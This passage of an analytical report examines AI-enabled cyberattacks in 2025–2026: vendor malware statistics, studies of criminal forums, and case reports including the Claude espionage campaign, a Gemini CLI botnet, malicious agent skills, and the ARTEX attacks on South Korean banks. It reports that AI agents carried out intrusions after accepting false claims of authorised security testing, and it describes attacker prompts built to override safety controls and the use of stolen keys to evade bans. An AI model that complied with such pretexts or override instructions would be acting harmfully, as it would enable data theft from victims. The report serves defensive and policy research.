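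### How both results can be true

Security products can block a file that has no signature, because many also watch what a program does when it runs, and a new password stealer behaves much like an old one. Unit 42 credits this behavioural detection and sandbox tests with catching the samples that reached customers. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, the company's own product blocked most samples before they could run. The 39% figure is therefore for one layer of defence, while Unit 42's claim to have blocked everything covers several.

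The two companies also studied different files, and Arctic Wolf's collection overlaps with Unit 42's records from customers' computers by only five months. Their percentages, 3.0% and 1.4%, measure different things. Unit 42's is the share of files found on customers' computers, while Arctic Wolf's is the share that analysts could connect to known attacks or groups. A file may have infected thousands of people or nobody, whether or not analysts know who wrote it.

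Both companies sell defences, and each reached a conclusion that suits its products. Palo Alto Networks concludes that existing products like its own already stop AI-linked malware. Arctic Wolf emphasises how much malware escapes signatures, and it sells a product that does not rely on them. These interests do not make either conclusion wrong, and both companies agree that AI has so far changed how people write malware more than how the malware behaves. But outsiders cannot check the customer records behind Unit 42's figures.

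Reports that count attacks give much higher figures. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. A report covered in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* links AI to most ransomware attacks. The meaning of such a figure depends on what counts as a link, which could range from an email translated by AI to an agent that runs the whole attack.

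Even if the 84% is right, it does not contradict Unit 42's 3%. Suppose criminals carry out 100 ransomware attacks in a year, each with a different program, and 84 of the programs are linked to AI. If public collections hold 2,800 AI-linked files, including those 84, then AI is linked to 84% of the attacks, but only 3% of the AI-linked files were used in an attack.

Figures for losses are rarer and cover other crimes. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites the FBI's count of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Fraud often needs no malware, and the total does not show how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

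### What criminals write about AI

Academic studies of criminal forums provide evidence from researchers who do not sell security products. The broadest, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to find the rest by looking for discussions of coding with AI. The model flagged only 2.7% of all the threads, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

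Forum members found AI useful mainly for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Most of those who used it for programming already knew how to program, and they used it for routine work. Beginners got little from it that they could not get from ready-made malicious scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make remote-access trojans harder to detect.

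This conflicts with Arctic Wolf's conclusion that AI enables people who previously could not build working malware to do so. Both could be partly right. A beginner who spends a weekend with a chatbot may produce a new file that ends up in a malware repository, yet be no more dangerous than if he had downloaded an existing program. Arctic Wolf would count the new file as a sign of wider access to malware, while Hughes and colleagues would see little change in what the beginner can do.

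Hughes and colleagues' most relevant finding for malware distribution is that these forums had no market for AI services that spread malware or manage infected computers. They argue that such a market, or at least a set of shared guides, would have appeared by now if the tools worked well. This is reasonable, because the same forums trade in almost everything else an attacker needs. But their own evidence suggests another explanation, which is that attackers don't need a criminal market for something legitimate companies sell by subscription. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' ordinary agents.

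Forum members also complained about safeguards. From late 2024, ways around mainstream models' refusals became hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some people turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals add enough difficulty to discourage unskilled users, even though determined users can get around them. This is some of the best evidence that refusals affect real offenders as well as test scores. The evidence may be weaker now, because the complaints about open-weight models predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

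The researchers later extended their collection of threads to July 2026 and read another 575. From January 2026, many forum members adopted Claude for coding, again mostly for general programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Members had begun to trade agent skills, and some used agents to handle routine administration and run bots. Scams offering fake access to Claude also became more common, which suggests strong demand for the model but does not show what buyers wanted it for.

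### AI tools made for crime

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots for criminals, of which WormGPT is the best known. Hughes and colleagues read forum discussions of these products and found mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future. The makers of one product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette read 160 threads and found little successful use of purpose-built criminal models. Lin and colleagues examined 212 malicious services in 2023 and found that they relied on only eight underlying systems.

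For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), researchers searched three criminal forums for the names of AI models whose restrictions had been removed, and collected 16,106 listings. After filtering and manual checks, 32 remained that actually concerned the models. Twenty of these advertised applications built on the models, for purposes that included writing malicious code. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a similar application on one's own computer. The advertisements don't show that anyone bought the applications or that they work.

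### How far talk reflects use

Sundriyal and colleagues searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 expressions related to AI, such as "ChatGPT" or "deepfake". The posts and comments covered February 2018 to January 2026, and only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contained any of the expressions. The monthly rate of mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT. The hacking community, where members discuss malware, accounted for 62% of the mentions. The communities for the last two stages of a fraud, attacking banks and laundering the money, had eight in total.

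Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that criminals have taken up AI for learning and preparation but barely use it in the later stages. The Anthropic study of banned accounts also found mostly preparation, though neither source covers the later stages well. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to help launder money has no reason to mention it in a forum post about bank transfers. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the lack of posts about later-stage use reflects a real limit, a delay in adoption, or the way people talk on a semi-public forum.

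Forum posts can exaggerate how much people use AI for malware when sellers advertise products that don't work and beginners repeat news stories. They can also understate it, because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret, and the most capable groups tend to avoid open forums. People who ask a model for help with malware, as many of the users Anthropic banned did, also don't need to mention it on a forum.

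Discussion of a technique can decline because the technique works. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined. They suggest that members had shared methods that worked and no longer needed to discuss them. If the same happened with malware, forum discussion would decline as AI-linked malware became more common.

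## Case reports of attacks that used AI agents

A case report reconstructs one attack from the attacker's account records, files on a server the attacker used, or traces in the victim's network. A sound report proves that a kind of attack has happened at least once outside a laboratory, but it can't show how often. Suppose a year's reports describe ten attacks that used AI agents. The true total would be about 20 if investigators detect and publish half of all such attacks, or about 2,000 if they detect and publish one in 200, and the reports would look the same either way.

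In some of the cases below, attackers used a general-purpose assistant, such as a coding agent sold to programmers. In others, they used a platform built for breaking into computers that runs on an ordinary language model. Few of the cases involve malware distribution. Most are intrusions, in which an attacker breaks into an organisation's systems, usually to copy data.

### Espionage with a coding agent

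In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude for espionage. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

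If staff time was the group's only limit, it could attack five to ten times as many targets when its staff had to do only 10% to 20% of the work (1 ÷ 0.2 and 1 ÷ 0.1). But these percentages don't measure how important the staff's decisions were. Choosing whom to attack may take a person a minute and matter more than hours of automated searching.

The users got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude had no evidence for this beyond the users' own claims, as with the permission claims described earlier. The deception's success shows that Claude's refusals did not stop the campaign, but it does not show how many requests Claude declined.

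IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by a policy research group, describes the operation's impact as unknown. It also says the campaign appears to be the first publicly known one in which AI carried out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The security company ZeroFox, citing the news site The Register, reports four successful intrusions, or about one target in eight. That count does not establish the impact, because some networks may hold far more valuable information than others.

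Anthropic later concluded that the most dangerous attackers will stand out for the scaffolds they build around a model, which let it link the stages of an attack without help. In 2025 a group had to be able to build its own scaffold to do this, but by the following summer anyone could download one.

In a separate case, the security company Huntress recovered a script from an intrusion in June 2026. Like the malware that Google found in real attacks, the script contains no record of refusals.

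### Malicious skills in open repositories

The case closest to malware distribution comes from ESET, an antivirus vendor that examined 900,000 agent skills in public repositories. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number ESET considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000 in the first half of 2026. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, or about one in 300 of those examined.

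A malicious agent skill can spread the same way as an infected game or a fake application. An attacker uploads it with a description that makes it sound useful, and a user installs it. The user's agent may then send private data to the attacker, or download and run malware. One set of tools had legitimate security-testing features but could also steal passwords and keep privileged access to the computer.

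The agent in this case belongs to the victim. ESET's figures do not show that an agent wrote, uploaded or advertised any of the skills, and a person could have done all three. The relevant refusal would come from the victim's agent when it reads the skill's instructions, so the case is more like prompt injection than direct misuse.

Some of the 3,000 malicious skills are tools that sellers openly offer to other attackers, not traps. The figure also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The fivefold rise may partly reflect growth in the repositories or better detection by ESET. Still, the figures show that people are trying this method of distribution more than a handful of times, which most case reports cannot establish.

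### A small botnet and an agent that got stuck

In a case that emerged in July 2026, the attacker was the agent's own user. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how a man used Google's coding agent to build a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one person's control. He told the agent that he was an authorised security tester, and it accepted this claim.

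This case was direct misuse of a general-purpose assistant, and it went further than the benchmark tasks because a botnet is made up of other people's computers. The confirmed harm is loss of control over a small number of machines, which is much less than the harm from a large ransomware attack. However, botnets can grow, and their operators can use them to send spam or install other malware.

Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an August 2026 attack in which the attacker ran Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, on a DeepSeek model. The agent gathered information about the targets and listed their weaknesses, but did not get past their login barriers when it tried to break in by itself. The attacker then took over, used what the agent had found, and stole data.

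A count of "AI-enabled attacks" would include this case, and the data theft is confirmed. But the targets' login systems stopped the agent from breaking in, so the case is evidence that the agent sped up preparation, not that it carried out an intrusion on its own. A refusal rate would not reflect the protection those login systems gave, and a more capable model might get past them.

### An attack agent caught by a decoy

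Symantec, another security company, set up a honeypot, a decoy system for studying attackers, that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, it captured the full instructions of an agent designed to run attacks on its own, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026).

The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without a person's approval. It was meant to search for targets, break in, steal passwords, install programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, and reinfect computers whose owners had removed those programs. Because the agent would install the malware itself, distribution would not require an advertisement or a deceived user.

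The honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the attacker intended and how the attack was designed, but not that it caused any loss. It also doesn't show whether a commercial model would have refused. The operators seem to have expected refusals, because they included layers of instructions meant to override models' safety controls and presented password theft as ordinary software development. Symantec's researchers see the agent as a sign that attackers are moving from tricking public chatbots to building AI into their own tools, though the override instructions suggest that these tools still depend partly on tricking models.

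The agent was also designed to run on other people's AI services without paying. The victim pays instead, and the operators avoid account bans because any account involved belongs to someone else. Such attacks could make an AI company's misuse records misleading. For example, the company might find malicious requests in the account of a business whose access key had been stolen. Closing the account would hurt the business more than the attacker, who could switch to another stolen key.

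The honeypot received over 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, including requests from the captured agent. Any system on the open internet attracts automated scans, so this total is not a count of attacks by AI agents.

### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is the best-documented attack platform of 2026. Its developer released it as an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which specialists try, with permission, to break into an organisation's systems. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents plans the steps and carries them out. ARTEX is a scaffold with no language model of its own, so it connects to models from other companies.

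Attackers adopted ARTEX quickly. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, puts the release in July and the first known malicious use in August or earlier. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August, which would shorten the interval.

The clearest losses come from South Korea, where someone attacked a series of banks between late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attacker stole data. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By early October, four had published how many customers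 were affected. The figures below come from Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) and Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

| Bank | People affected |
|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | about 40,000 |
| Shinhan Bank | about 25,000 |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 |
| Hana Bank | 89 |

These add up to about 65,200 people. The FBI gives a total of about 67,000. The other 1,800 or so may be customers of other institutions, or the difference may come from rounding and later updates. Lee reports that Shinhan's stolen records included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. A fraudster could use them to make a convincing call about a loan, and South Korea's financial regulator warned customers about phishing and loan scams. The established harm is the loss of privacy, and none of these figures measures money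 stolen.

The division of labour between the attacker and the AI agents is also clearer than in most cases, because the attacker left files exposed on servers. CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one internet address and found an ARTEX installation there. A related server held records of earlier sessions with AI agents. According to Coker, the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where stolen Korean data is sold. Agents therefore did much of the technical work for a person who wanted money and was looking for buyers.

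There is good evidence about the attack, but the attacker's identity is unconfirmed. CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It names a 26-year-old in China as a possible suspect but cannot confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). The evidence exists because the attacker was careless. A more careful person could have done the same damage without leaving evidence that AI was involved.

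### The models behind ARTEX

In the bank attacks, ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, but ran some of its sessions on models from Zhipu AI and xAI. Because a coding agent's scaffold and model can come from different companies, readers can't tell which company's model was used from news reports that name only Claude Code.

Coker's account of the investigation mentions no refusals. The attacker's instructions described the work as penetration testing, the same kind of pretext that worked in the Claude and Gemini cases. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the attackers' installations that investigators examined because they are capable, cheap, and show no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. The lack of guardrails is consistent with laboratory tests by Kassianik and colleagues, in which DeepSeek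 v4 Flash refused none of the hacking exercises.

A platform that works with many models also weakens the protection that any one of them provides. If an attacker can send a refused request to another model, the attacker fails only when every model refuses, so

chance that all models refuse ≤ lowest refusal rate among them

If three models refuse a certain kind of request 95%, 80% and 5% of the time, all three will refuse the same request at most 5% of the time, however their refusals overlap. Refusals by the first two still limit the attacker if those models are much more capable than the third, but in the bank attacks a cheap model was capable enough.

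The pretext was also plausible. ARTEX's developer said it was meant to help organisations test and improve their security, and a bank's own testers could have sent a model much the same instructions as the thief did.

### Withdrawal of the code

On October 8, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings, the developer of ARTEX announced that there would be no more public versions. The Straits Times reports that the developer cited misuse of the tool, opposed illegal use and denied responsibility for it. The code then disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

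Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition survived elsewhere. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes one offshoot, AntiFox, that attackers were using in November to search for passwords and break into cloud accounts. A developer cannot recall a scaffold after publishing it, just as Moonshot cannot recall its model weights.

People run ARTEX from control panels called consoles, and counts of these help show how far it spread. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. The FBI reports over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, a figure Greig traces to the internet-scanning company Censys. The two counts probably include many of the same machines.

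ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports a much larger total of 8,427 exposed consoles in scans from June 1 to November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. The total is larger partly because it covers almost six months of scans and so includes consoles that had since closed. A console might also be counted twice if its operator moved it to a new address.

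ARTEX kept spreading after its withdrawal, but the 90% figure doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the spread. The bank attacks made ARTEX famous in the same week, and many security teams would have installed a copy to study it. The number of exposed consoles may overstate the number of attackers, because researchers and testers own some of the consoles, or understate it, because scans cannot find consoles behind a firewall.

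Check Point also learned from the consoles that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to find weaknesses, break in and pursue it, often with very little human involvement. These observations cover only attackers who left their control panels open to the internet. More careful attackers may supervise their agents more closely or use them in ways that nobody has yet observed.

### Other groups and the FBI's December notice

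An espionage group also used ARTEX, with DeepSeek and another commercial model, against several high-value targets, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. Symantec found the same method of avoiding costs and bans in the instructions it captured, but here investigators saw it in operation.

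Microsoft linked ARTEX to Chinese state-backed attackers who compromised ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other organisations' computers. According to the FBI's alert, the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But the version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the original, refers to attempted sign-ins instead. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the attackers could have entered far fewer than 2,250 systems.

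According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX agents showed that they could alter the system through which an organisation distributes its iPhone apps. An attacker who controls such a system could send malware to everyone who trusts the organisation, without having to write a persuasive advertisement. The FBI describes this as a demonstrated capability and does not say how many phones, if any, were infected this way.

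On December 5, the FBI published a wider warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here just means AI. The agency uses the term because of an executive order by the Trump administration, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and reports that campaigns since at least October have targeted organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement.

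*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the notice names no victims. The notice also reports no arrests and does not give the number of incidents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Both agencies work with victims and have access to evidence that companies do not publish, so their statements deserve weight. But "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred, and an outsider cannot calculate a trend from it.

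Investigators may also have to infer the use of AI from an attacker's behaviour. The FBI describes AI agents as faster than people and quick to change a failed request. Ordinary attack programs are also fast, so speed alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for the bank attacks because the attacker's own files showed which tools the attacker used.

According to the December notice, some attackers avoid traditional malware. They take over the accounts and access keys that programs use to communicate with one another, so their activity looks like normal business. An agent can cause a large loss this way, and antivirus telemetry would miss much of the activity. Unit 42's finding that only 3.0% of AI-linked malware samples reached customers' computers is therefore weak evidence about such intrusions.

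Some of that autumn's malware also had no known connection to agents. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that in November, attackers used a flaw in the website tool Optimizely to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom. The attack came within days of the FBI's ARTEX alert and during a series of unrelated outages, and many people suspected a link. An FBI official said that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to any of these events, according to *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026).

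### Whether the attacks would have happened anyway

Even a well-documented attack leaves the marginal risk unknown. That is the added loss due to AI:

added loss = actual loss − loss the same attacker would have caused by other means

In a case report, investigators can measure only the actual loss. They have to estimate the other term from what they know about the attacker, because it describes something that never happened.

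The methods were mostly old. Symantec's researchers found no new techniques in the agent they captured, and the FBI said ARTEX's users ran familiar techniques at machine speed. A skilled person could therefore have carried out many of these attacks without an agent. But the FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

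The bank attacks support the claim about speed better than the claim about expertise. CrowdStrike concluded that AI tools can help a criminal carry out several intrusions in a short time. It also said the attacker used these tools alongside traditional methods, so the attacker may not have been a beginner who depended on ARTEX.

The losses were also concentrated at two banks, Yegaram and Shinhan, which account for about 65,000 of the 67,000 people affected, or 97%. How much AI added to the number of victims therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker would have broken into these two banks without it, even if AI made every other intrusion possible. The reported break-ins at these banks' peers exposed only around a hundred customers each, so a count of intrusions would not show how many victims were due to AI.

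Someone else might have stolen the data of both banks' customers a month later if the weaknesses had remained. Attackers who search faster find such weaknesses sooner, which leaves the banks less time to repair them. The loss added by a faster search therefore depends on how quickly the banks would have made the repairs, and no record of the attacker's requests could show that.
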